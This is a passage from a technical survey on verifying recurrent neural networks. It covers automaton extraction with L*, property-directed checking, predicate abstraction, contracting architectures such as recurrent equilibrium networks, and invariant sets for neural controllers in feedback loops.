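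### Learning an automaton from questions

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of questions. A membership query asks whether the target language contains a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies a string that it misclassifies.

The following run begins like an example in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), for the language with even numbers of both symbols:

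1. The language contains the empty string but not 0 or 1, so the learner needs at least two states. After asking about 00 and 01 as well, it proposes an automaton with two.
2. The teacher replies with 11, which the automaton wrongly rejects. The learner had treated 0 and 1 as leading to the same state, but adding another 0 separates them, since the language contains 00 but not 10. It now proposes three states.
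3. The teacher replies with 011, which the automaton wrongly accepts. This separates 01 from 1, and the fourth state makes the automaton correct.

If a finite automaton for the language exists and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest one. A membership query can be answered by running the trained network once. Equivalence queries are difficult because they concern infinitely many strings.

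### Extraction from trained networks

Older methods avoid equivalence queries by dividing the hidden states directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, collected the hidden vectors that a network produced on sample strings and grouped them into K clusters. They treated each cluster as a state and kept the most frequent transitions. With ten training runs and K from 3 to 15, they extracted 130 automata for each type of network and each Tomita grammar.

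Every network had reached 100% accuracy on its training strings. Yet on grammars 5 and 6, only two types of network yielded a correct automaton, and both multiply the input and the hidden state together. LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks never yielded one. On grammar 2, the automata from simple recurrent networks were close to 100% accurate on average, but only about 10% of them made no errors on the test strings. For a proof, the share of error-free automata matters more than average accuracy, because one wrong transition can make the proof miss a bad string.

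Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network as the teacher for L*. To answer an equivalence query, they build a second automaton by partitioning the hidden states and explore it in parallel with the one L* has proposed. When the two automata classify a string differently, they check the string against the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample; otherwise, they refine the partition.

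The method extracted the correct automaton from GRU networks for all seven Tomita grammars, in under 2 seconds each. This suggests that the earlier failures on GRUs came at least partly from the clustering. Of 54 networks trained on random languages, 36 yielded an automaton for exactly the language the network was meant to learn. In another case the two automata agreed too early, on a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the automata does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

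The counterexamples can also reveal errors that testing missed. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses with no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem".

Ororbia, Xing and colleagues (2017) found that in some cases an extracted automaton is more accurate than its network. This helps if the aim is to recover the intended rule, but a verifier that checks the automaton would miss the network's mistakes.

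These methods need a finite set of input symbols. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend extraction to real-valued inputs by using automata whose transitions each cover a set of inputs. Their algorithm learns from recorded runs without a teacher.

### Checking the property while learning

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the property on every automaton that L* proposes instead of waiting for an accurate one. The property is itself an automaton A, which accepts every string that the network R is allowed to accept. The method works as follows:

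1. L* questions the network and proposes an automaton H.
2. A model checker looks for a string that H accepts and A rejects.
3. If there is one, the network runs on it. If the network accepts it too, the method reports a real error and stops. Otherwise H is wrong about the string, and L* uses it to improve H.
4. If there is no such string, the method samples random strings and looks for one that R accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* improves H. If not, the method reports "property satisfied".

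The experiments checked 138 properties of LSTMs trained on 30 random languages with five-letter alphabets, with a limit of 10 minutes per property. They compared the method with plain random testing and with extracting an automaton and then checking it.

| Method | Properties with an error found | Average time (s) | Average length of error string | Average number of strings run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
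| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking while learning was fastest, but random testing found more errors. So at least 13 of the 29 properties for which the new method found no error were false.

Its shorter error strings make the cause easier to see. In one case the network wrongly accepted abcee, and abce formed a loop in the learned automaton. The network also wrongly accepted every string made by repeating that loop up to 100 times. For 81 of the 109 errors, Khmelnitsky and colleagues found a loop that produced more than 20 such strings.

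The method was also tested on seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, for tracing infections. The property checked was that each person in an accepted chain had met the next. The method found an error of length two in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average, using automata with only two states. These are too crude to describe the network, but they can still point to an error, which is then confirmed by running the network.

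### What "property satisfied" means

An error report is certain to be correct, because the network has accepted a forbidden string. A report of "property satisfied" means only that, with confidence 1 − γ, a random string violates the property with probability below ε. The experiments used 0.0005 for both ε and γ, and generated strings by choosing letters at random and stopping with a fixed probability after each letter.

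The reasoning takes two steps. The model checker has proved that A accepts everything H accepts, so any string that violates the property is one that R accepts and H rejects. If such strings had probability ε or more, N random samples would miss them all with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN).

N must be at least 15,202 for this to be at most 0.0005. L* may propose many automata, and each could pass by luck, so the method starts with about 16,600 samples and adds about 1,400 for each later equivalence test.

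An error rate below 0.0005 still allows infinitely many violations. With five equally likely letters, at most one string in 3,125 begins with abcde, so a network whose only errors were accepting these strings would have an error rate of at most 0.00032. The error rate also depends on the chosen distribution, and an attacker or an unusual user doesn't pick letters at random.

Random testing without an automaton gives the same kind of guarantee, so the automaton helps find errors but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. In a related approach, *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* learns an automaton for the forbidden strings that the network accepts. If this automaton accepts no strings, the result is again a bound on the probability of a violation.

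Extraction does give a proof in one case. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the hidden vectors themselves as the automaton's states. If two strings lead to exactly the same vector, the network will produce the same outputs for both whatever symbols follow. If every symbol leads from each vector found to one already found, the automaton matches the network exactly, and these vectors form an inductive invariant.

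On a real computer, the search for new vectors always ends, but the list may be far too long to compute. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) therefore extracts much smaller machines from recurrent controllers. Its equivalence proofs apply to these machines, and to the networks only under additional conditions.

### Checking each transition against the network

A safety proof only needs the finite machine to over-approximate the network, not match it exactly. Every step the network can take must have a corresponding transition in the machine. Predicate abstraction builds such a machine from a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates. Network states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. The machine gets a transition from one abstract state to another if a solver finds that some network state in the first can step to one in the second.

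The two-unit network from the first section, with a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a) and start (1, 0), is an example. With a ≤ 1 as the only predicate, there are two abstract states, a good one where a ≤ 1 and a bad one where a > 1. The solver finds a transition from the good state to the bad one, because (0, 5) leads to (5, 0). Replaying this step from the real starting state gives (0, 0.5), which is good, so the alarm is false. To remove it, the verifier computes the condition that must hold before a step for a ≤ 1 to hold after it. This condition is ReLU(b) ≤ 1, which is equivalent to b ≤ 1, and the verifier adds b ≤ 1 as a second predicate. Together the two predicates form the invariant from the first section, which the verifier has found from a failed proof.

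*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this technique to feedforward networks that choose actions in planning problems, such as moving blocks or sliding tiles. The method adds a transition only if the solver finds a state in which the network chooses that action. Each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the runs are. If no unsafe abstract state is reachable, the real states inside the reachable abstract ones form an inductive invariant, and the policy is safe for all time.

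The first version needed predicates chosen by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), generate them from false alarms. An alarm may be false because the network would not choose the action that the abstract path requires. In that case, the tool compares the state where the network chooses differently with one where it chooses the required action, and adds bounds that separate the two states.

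The experiments covered 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. The main version of the tool proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided after 12 hours. The safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours and used 19 to 128 predicates. The general model checker nuXmv, given the same problems, proved none safe.

The method is complete for these problems because every variable is an integer within fixed limits, so there are finitely many states, and each refinement separates at least two that had been together. With real-valued hidden states, refinement could continue forever. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the approach to actions with random outcomes, where it gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

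### A network that counts

Some recurrent networks have no equivalent finite automaton at all. Consider the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Four ReLU units can recognise it:

u′ = ReLU(u + xₐ), v′ = ReLU(v + x_b), f′ = ReLU(f − x_b), e′ = ReLU(e + xₐ − f).

Here xₐ is 1 when the symbol is a and 0 otherwise, and x_b is defined the same way for b. The network starts with f = 1 and the other units at 0. The unit u counts the a's, v counts the b's, f drops to 0 at the first b, and e becomes positive if an a comes after a b. The network accepts if u = v and e = 0.

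An automaton with N states cannot match a network that accepts a string of a's followed by b's exactly when it has equally many of each. Among the N + 1 strings made up of 0 to N a's, two must lead the automaton to the same state. Let these have i and j a's. If we add i b's to each, the automaton gives the same answer for both, although only the first string belongs to the language.

A sampling test can easily miss a difference between the automaton and the network. Suppose L* proposes an automaton that accepts aⁿbⁿ only up to n = 5, and the property is that no accepted string is longer than 10 symbols. The automaton satisfies the property, but the network violates it at aaaaaabbbbbb. If both letters are equally likely, fewer than one random string in 100,000 reveals the difference, whatever the average length. The automaton therefore has at least an 85% chance of passing a test with 16,600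 samples. The test would correctly establish that the automaton and the network rarely disagree on random strings, even though the network violates the property on infinitely many strings.

Weiss and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained to recognise balanced brackets. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets nested up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds L* reached depth 8, whereas random sampling reached only 2 or 3. Yellin and Weiss, in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for the pattern in such a sequence of automata and turn it into a context-free grammar, which can describe nesting of any depth. The grammar is generalised from finitely many automata, so it still needs a proof that it matches the network.

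Over-approximation still works for some properties of the counting network. To prove that no accepted string has an a after a b, we can ignore u and v and record only whether f is 1 or 0 and whether e is positive. Three abstract states are reachable, and e stays positive once it becomes positive. The proof covers strings of every length. A property that depends on the two counts being equal needs an invariant that relates u to v, which no finite set of states can express for unlimited counts.

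In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, adding 1 to u has no effect once u reaches 2²⁴ (16,777,216). The deployed network would therefore accept some strings with more a's than b's, and a proof about exact real numbers would not reveal this error.

### State-space models and transformers

*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) does the reverse, using a learned automaton as the starting point for training a state-space model.

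Transformers have no hidden state of fixed size, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with running totals can compute their attention step exactly. The paper then approximates this network by a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. A separate test checks whether the automaton and the model agree, and the paper treats a pass as a certificate that the automaton can be used to reason about the model. The formal guarantees apply to a restricted kind of transformer.

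Other automata serve as explanations. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains GRUs to warn when a language-model agent is about to fail, and extracts small automata that show how each alert arose. The automata raised 71% to 98% of the GRUs' alerts. On three of the four benchmarks, 64% to 88% of the automata's own alerts matched a GRU alert, and on the fourth only 37% to 76% did. This level of agreement may be enough to help a developer diagnose a failure, but a proof about such an automaton would not apply to the GRU.

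*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a finite model of the network and proves how the two are related. The model keeps the likely continuations of an input, with the network's own probabilities, and sends the rest to special end states for unlikely, invalid or overlong outputs. If 90% of the probability reaches a successful output and 4% reaches these special states, the network's true probability of success is between 90% and 94%. The bound requires no sampling, but it applies to only one input at a time and becomes loose if many outputs exceed the length limit.

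## Recurrent networks that are stable by construction

The methods so far start with a trained network and look for an invariant, or a finite machine, that covers its behaviour. A designer can avoid this search by choosing an architecture that has an invariant of a known form for every setting of the weights, so the guarantee holds however training changes them. Many such architectures are contractions, meaning any two runs with the same inputs approach each other at a geometric rate.

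Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a network contracting if there are constants K > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 such that any two runs h and g with the same inputs satisfy

|hₜ − gₜ| ≤ K·αᵗ·|h₀ − g₀|

at every step t. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use a stricter version, in which every single step multiplies the distance by at most some λ < 1.

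### An invariant for pairs of runs

Suppose two runs start from the same state but receive slightly different inputs. Each step multiplies the existing difference d by at most λ, and the difference in the inputs adds at most ε, so

d′ ≤ λd + ε.

After n steps, d is at most ε(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹), which is below ε/(1 − λ) if λ and ε are positive. To express this as an inductive invariant, we take a pair of hidden states, one from each run, as the state of the transition system. The invariant is the set of pairs that differ by at most ε/(1 − λ). Initiation holds because both runs start in the same hidden state, and consecution holds because λ·ε/(1 − λ) + ε = ε/(1 − λ).

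The unit h′ = tanh(0.5h + x) has λ = 0.5, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the bound is 2ε. If the inputs differ by at most 0.01, the hidden states differ by at most 0.01 after one step, 0.015 after two and 0.0175 after three, and never by more than 0.02. Near h = 0, where tanh is steepest, actual differences come very close to this limit. If the inputs are near 2, tanh is almost flat and the difference settles at about 0.03ε, so the bound is much too loose there.

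The same argument bounds a single run. The unit stays at 0 when every input is 0, so if every input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, h stays between −0.2 and 0.2.

When a network has several units, the shape of the invariant depends on which measure of distance shrinks. Xie and Alanwar found an example where boxes diverge even though the network is contracting. The ordinary Euclidean distance shrinks in that example, so a disk works as the invariant. A proof of contraction therefore also gives a suitable shape.

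### Four neighbouring properties

Several other stability properties resemble contraction. Each network in the last column has the property in its row but does not contract.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output for bounded input | If the inputs stay within limits, so do the outputs | h′ = tanh(2h + x) |
| Input-to-state stability | The state's size is at most a fading multiple of its starting size, plus an amount that depends on the largest input | h′ = tanh(x·h) |
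| Lipschitz bound γ from input to output | For two runs from the same start, the outputs differ by at most γ times as much as the inputs | h′ = h, with output h |
| Echo state property | The effect of the starting state eventually vanishes | h′ = tanh(h) |

The first network always stays between −1 and 1, but with x = 0, runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 separate and end near 0.96 and −0.96. The second returns to 0 as soon as its input is 0, but a constant input of 2 separates the two runs in the same way. The third ignores its input, so runs from the same start are always identical, but those from different starts never approach each other. In the fourth, differences between runs shrink to 0, but more slowly than at any geometric rate. Starting from 1, h is still about 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 200.

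The echo state property is named after echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training only fits the output layer. Revay and colleagues treat the property as another name for contraction, although the usual definition doesn't require a particular rate of convergence.

The Lipschitz bound also measures differences over the whole run, as the square root of the sum of their squares. A disturbance of ε at each of T steps has size ε√T by this measure, so the resulting bound on the change in the last output grows with √T, while the bound from contraction does not grow with T.

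### Limits on the recurrent weights

For the network h′ = tanh(Wh + Ux), Miller and Hardt require the spectral norm of W to be below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. After every training update, they compute the singular values of W and reduce any that are too large.

LSTMs need tighter limits because their gates also depend on the hidden state. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, the absolute weights in each row of the recurrent matrices for the input and output gates must sum to less than 0.1. The limit is 0.025 for the candidate values and 0.01 for the forget gate. Miller and Hardt call these conditions fairly restrictive.

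A norm limit can also reject a network that contracts. The two-unit network from the first section, a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a), has a weight matrix with norm exactly 1, because a difference of 1 in b becomes a difference of 1 in a. Suppose we instead measure the distance between two runs by

V = (Δa)² + 2(Δb)²,

where Δa and Δb are the differences in a and b. After a step, V is at most (Δb)² + 2(0.5Δa)², which is exactly half its previous value. The network therefore contracts, but proving it requires a measure of distance that gives b more weight.

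### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues let training choose the measure of distance together with the weights. Their recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, has a hidden state x, an input u and a vector of neuron outputs w:

x′ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + bₓ

w = σ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + bᵥ)

The output is another linear combination of x, w and u. Because w appears on both sides of the second equation, computing w requires solving that equation, and a solution is called an equilibrium. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the network can compute their values in order. Ordinary deep feedforward networks are a special case.

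A REN contracts if there are a positive definite matrix P and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which the matrix

```
[  P       −C₁ᵀΛ ]     [ Aᵀ  ]
[ −ΛC₁      W    ]  −  [ B₁ᵀ ] P [ A  B₁ ]        where W = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ
```

is positive definite. (A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z.)

To see why this is enough, take two runs with the same input. Let Δx and Δw be their differences in x and w, let Δv be the difference in the arguments of σ, and measure distance by V = ΔxᵀPΔx. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the combined vector (Δx, Δw) gives

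V′ < V − 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw).

The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh, so each entry of Δw is zero or has the same sign as the matching entry of Δv, and is never larger in size. The subtracted term therefore cannot be negative, so V falls. Because the inequality is strict for every nonzero difference, V falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

For the unit tanh(0.5h + x), we have A = 0, B₁ = 1, C₁ = 0.5 and D₁₁ = 0. With P = Λ = 1, the matrix is [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], which is positive definite. If we replace 0.5 with a weight c, suitable values of P and Λ exist exactly when |c| < 1.

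*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the contraction condition also guarantees a unique solution for w.

### From free parameters to stable weights

Checking this condition after every training update would be slow, and an update could break it. Revay and colleagues first rewrite it with an invertible matrix E and the products F = EA, G = EB₁, M = ΛC₁ and N = ΛD₁₁. The network contracts if, for some positive definite Q, the matrix

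```
[ E + Eᵀ − Q     −Mᵀ             Fᵀ ]
[ −M             2Λ − N − Nᵀ     Gᵀ ]
[ F              G               Q  ]
```

is positive definite. They then construct the matrix first and read the weights from it:

1. Take any square matrix X and compute H = XᵀX + δI, where δ is a small positive number. H is positive definite whatever X is.
2. Divide H into three rows and three columns of blocks, and set F = H₃₁, G = H₃₂, Q = H₃₃ and M = −H₂₁.
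3. Set E = ½(H₁₁ + Q + Y − Yᵀ), where Y is another free matrix. This makes E + Eᵀ − Q equal to H₁₁.
4. Write H₂₂ as D − L − Lᵀ, where D is diagonal and L has entries only below the diagonal. Set Λ = ½D and N = L.
5. Recover A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹G, C₁ = Λ⁻¹M and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹N.

The other weights don't affect contraction, so they can take any value. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust X and Y without constraints, because every choice of X and Y gives a contracting network.

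For example, take one state and one neuron, ignore the tiny δ, and let X have the rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Then H has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The steps give E = 1.5, A = 0, B₁ = 2/3, Λ = 1, C₁ = 1 and D₁₁ = 0. If the input has weight 1, the unit is

x′ = ⅔·σ(x + u),

which contracts with λ = 2/3. Changing the −1 in X to −10 raises Λ to 50.5 and M to 10, so C₁ falls to about 0.2 and the unit still contracts.

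A larger inequality of the same kind also enforces a Lipschitz bound γ, which the designer can choose before training. Every contracting REN of this form has a finite Lipschitz bound, but without this inequality the bound may be large.

### Faster successors

Finding the equilibrium at every step takes time, so *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes D₁₁ and replaces the single activation function with a deep feedforward network whose Lipschitz bound is 1. The paper parameterises the linear part to be contracting, with a Lipschitz bound below 1 from the deep network's output back to its input. This is a small-gain argument, in which a difference that passes once around the loop comes back smaller.

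R2DN computed its outputs 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than a REN on a graphics processor. On a control task, a step took 16.8 microseconds instead of 767. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, though R2DN was slightly worse at modelling aircraft vibrations and at classifying images one pixel at a time, and better at estimating the state of a chemical process. These experiments tested only contracting networks without a prescribed Lipschitz bound. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) reduces the size of a REN's hidden state while keeping its guarantees.

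*L2RU* (2025) builds an L₂ bound γ into state-space models, which means that the total size of the output over the whole run is at most γ times that of the input. Each layer is a linear system with such a bound, followed by a nonlinear function with a Lipschitz bound, and the bound for the whole model holds for every setting of its parameters. One version covers every linear system with the given bound whose input and output have the same dimension. A second version also allows different dimensions and takes less computation, but it leaves out some systems that satisfy the bound.

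### The decay terms of Mamba

Mamba also has some stability built in. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, write the decay factor of each channel as

a = exp(Δ·A),

where the input determines the step size Δ. The software stores A in a form that keeps it at or below zero, and Δ cannot be negative, so a cannot exceed 1. From this they prove that the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a small difference grows, is at most zero.

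An exponent of zero is weaker than contraction. If the step sizes shrink quickly enough, the product of the decay factors approaches a positive number instead of 0, so an old difference never disappears. Fixed weights and bounded inputs prevent this when A is negative, but the decay factor a can still be extremely close to 1.

The formula does give a simple bound on the state. For A < 0, the update that Halloran and colleagues analyse has the same form as the slow channels in the section on iterating sets:

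h′ = a·h + (1 − a)·q,

where q is the input times its current weight, divided by −A. The new state is a weighted average of h and q, so if q always lies between −M and M, that interval is an inductive invariant for h, however slowly the channel forgets.

Halloran and colleagues tested the practical effect of small errors by running models at lower numerical precision. Depending on the number format, accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark changed by an average of 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 or 0.41 for comparable transformers. This is only indirect evidence about the hidden state, which can change a lot without altering a multiple-choice answer.

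*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) gives conditions for input-to-state stability in continuous-time selective state-space models (SSMs). Without input, a single measure of the state's energy must fall at no less than a fixed rate for every setting the gates can produce. The input weights must also be bounded. If the channels are independent, the first condition means that they must all decay at no less than some shared minimum rate.

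They also turned a related, weaker condition into a training penalty and tested it on seven forecasting datasets with four forecast lengths each. The penalty reduced the average violation of the condition by 92% and changed the forecasting error by less than 0.02%, but the largest violation fell only from 2.60 to 1.90. A proof needs the condition to hold in every case, so reducing the average violation does not establish an invariant. When the researchers corrupted the inputs, the forecasting error more than doubled with or without the penalty.

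### Certified limits and accuracy

Revay and colleagues used recordings from an F-16 aircraft to measure how a guaranteed limit affects a network's prediction accuracy. A device shook one wing, and the networks predicted the readings of three accelerometers. After training, the researchers searched for the small change to the input that altered the output most.

| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Largest sensitivity found | Prediction error |
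|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The true sensitivity lies between the first two columns, so the tighter guarantees are close to the best possible for those networks. The network in the last row still contracts, and it was slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size. In one attack, the output of an unconstrained recurrent network changed 980 times as much as its input, and an LSTM's output changed 290 times as much. The factors for the RENs in the same comparison were 37 and 8.6.

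Contraction therefore cost no accuracy on this task, but a low guaranteed sensitivity did. Reducing the bound to 10 nearly doubled the prediction error.

### Forgetting

A contracting network cannot remember anything forever. To remember one bit, it would have to keep two runs that begin with different bits apart even when all later inputs are the same, but contraction brings their states together. Miller and Hardt prove that a contracting network is close to one that reads only the last k inputs. If λ = 0.9 and each input changes the state by at most 1, then k = 66 is enough to reproduce the state to within 0.01.

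Stability lets a verifier extend a bounded proof to runs of any length. Suppose the network starts at zero, and the verifier unrolls it for up to 66 steps and proves that its state stays within some limit with 0.01 to spare. Every longer run also stays within the limit, because its state is within 0.01 of one that the verifier has already checked.

A designer can lengthen the memory by moving λ closer to 1, but this weakens the deviation bound. With λ = 0.9, a difference can take about 7 steps to halve, and the bound is 10ε. With λ = 0.999, it can take 693 steps, and the bound is 1,000ε.

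This matters more for some tasks than for others. Miller and Hardt trained networks without constraints, then retrained them with the weight limits, keeping the other training settings the same. Lower is better on every measure except F1.

| Task and measure | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
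| Predicting words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability made little difference to the plain RNNs but made the LSTMs clearly worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt argue that the unconstrained LSTMs were also stable on the data, so they were not relying on very long memory. The strict weight limits may explain part of the gap, since they exclude many LSTMs that forget old inputs. However, stability on test data does not guarantee stability on other inputs.

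Slow forgetting can also be difficult for unconstrained networks. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) compares targets in which the influence of old inputs fades exponentially with targets in which it fades only polynomially. On the polynomial targets, the larger the network, the smaller the change to its weights that was enough to increase the error.

These results do not help with a task that requires lasting memory. The models that Xie and Alanwar trained for certification lost information in the same way. But a network that keeps its memory can still have an invariant. The unit h′ = tanh(2h + x) can store a bit as a value near 0.96 or −0.96. If later inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1, every h from 0.8 to 1 moves to a value between 0.90 and 0.98, so the interval from 0.8 to 1 is inductive and the unit keeps the bit forever. The distance between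 any two states in this interval shrinks to less than 0.37 of its size at each step. The unit contracts near each stored value but not over its whole range, so the invariant no longer follows from the architecture and someone has to find it.

### Settling in the wrong place

Contraction makes runs with the same inputs converge, but they may converge to unsafe behavior. With a constant input of x = 1, the unit tanh(0.5h + x) settles near 0.90 from every starting state, so every run would eventually violate a specification of h ≤ 0.8.

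A safety proof therefore also needs a reference run that is known to be safe by a margin at least as large as the deviation bound. For example, with a constant input of 0.2 and a start at 0, the unit's state h rises to about 0.365 and stays there. If the real inputs differ from 0.2 by at most 0.05, h can exceed the reference by at most 0.1, so it never exceeds 0.47. This proves h ≤ 0.5 but is too loose to prove h ≤ 0.45, which is also true because the actual maximum is about 0.44.

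State estimators have the same limitation. An estimator runs alongside a machine and infers the machine's full state from measurements. Revay and colleagues show that if a contracting estimator predicts each next state to within ρ when given the true current state, its eventual error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α) times a constant that depends on P. They trained a REN to estimate 51 values in a simulated chemical process from one measurement in the middle. The REN quickly approached the true state from a wrong initial estimate, whereas an ordinary simulation started from the same estimate did not. Contraction guarantees that any two estimates converge to each other, but their distance from the true state depends on ρ, and a small average training error does not bound the worst-case error.

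### A stable network in an unstable loop

Connecting a stable controller to a plant can produce an unstable loop. In the room-temperature example, the next deviation from the target is x′ = x + u + d, where x is the current deviation, u is the controller's output and d is a disturbance. A controller that computes u = −3x has no memory, so it contracts trivially. But without a disturbance the loop becomes x′ = −2x, and any deviation doubles in size at every step.

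The small-gain condition is one remedy. If the plant multiplies the size of a signal by at most γ₁, the controller by at most γ₂, and γ₁γ₂ < 1, signals cannot build up around the loop. The plant x′ = 0.5x + u has a gain of 2 from u to x, so any controller with a gain below 0.5 keeps the loop stable. *Free Parametrization of L₂-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses L2RU networks as controllers with a prescribed gain, for plants whose gain is finite and known.

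The condition is conservative because it does not depend on the sign of the feedback. The controller u = −x has a gain of 1 and does not satisfy the condition, but it gives x′ = −0.5x, which is stable. The room in the earlier example has no finite gain, since a constant u makes its temperature drift forever.

The other remedy, the Youla–Kučera parameterisation, starts with a simple controller that already stabilises a linear plant. A model of the plant predicts each measurement, and the network receives only the prediction errors. If the model is exact, the network's actions change the measurement and the prediction equally, so they cancel out of the error and don't feed back into the network. Revay and colleagues show that any contracting network can then be added without destabilising the plant.

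In the room, the basic controller could be u = −0.5x + v, where v is the network's contribution. The prediction error is then exactly the disturbance d, whatever the network does, and the deviation follows

x′ = 0.5x + v + d.

If d lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the network keeps v between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 is inductive, because 0.5·0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Revay and colleagues tested this design on a simulated linear plant whose control signal had to stay between −5 and 5. The network reacted strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, while a linear controller had to react in proportion and did not bring the output back to zero. Stability is guaranteed for every disturbance, but the limit on the control signal is not, because training enforced it only on a sample of disturbances. If the plant differs from its model, the prediction errors also depend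 on the network's actions, and the proof again needs a gain limit.

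## Invariant sets for a controller in a feedback loop

A stable controller can still produce an unstable loop, so a safety proof has to cover the controller and the plant together. If x is the plant's state, π the controller and w a disturbance, the closed loop is

x′ = f(x, π(x), w),

where f is the plant's rule and w can take any value in a known set W at each step. Unlike the recurrent controllers discussed earlier, π is a feedforward network here, so x is the whole state of the loop.

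In control theory, a set R is robustly invariant if f(x, π(x), w) is in R for every x in R and every w in W. This condition is consecution with w as the unknown input, so a robustly invariant set that contains every initial state is an inductive invariant.

A controlled invariant set has to meet a weaker condition, which is that from each state in the set, some permitted action keeps the next state inside. A good controller could therefore keep the system in the set, whereas robust invariance means that a particular controller does so.

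### A controller with limited force

Take the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control, any deviation from 0 grows by 20% per step. The controller computes −0.7x but cannot push harder than 1 in either direction, so u is −0.7x clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU units can express this:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1).

Clipping begins at |x| = 1/0.7, about 1.43. Below that, x′ = 0.5x + w. Above it, for positive x, x′ = 1.2x − 1 + w. In both ranges x′ rises with x, and the loop is symmetric, so the worst case in the interval [−r, r] is x = r with w = 0.1. The interval is invariant if this step does not go past r:

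- For r up to 1.43, the condition is 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, which means r ≥ 0.2.
- For larger r, it is 1.2r − 0.9 ≤ r, which means r ≤ 4.5.

So [−r, r] is invariant exactly when r is between 0.2 and 4.5.

Suppose the loop starts with |x| ≤ 4 and the property is |x| ≤ 5. The property is true because |x| ≤ 4 is inductive, since one step from x = 4 reaches at most 3.9. But |x| ≤ 5 is not inductive, because a disturbance of 0.1 takes the state from x = 5 to 5.1. If the disturbance stays at 0.1, the state continues to 5.22, 5.36 and 5.54, and its distance from 4.5 grows by 20% per step. Once the state is beyond 5.5, even a disturbance of −0.1 at every step cannot bring it back.

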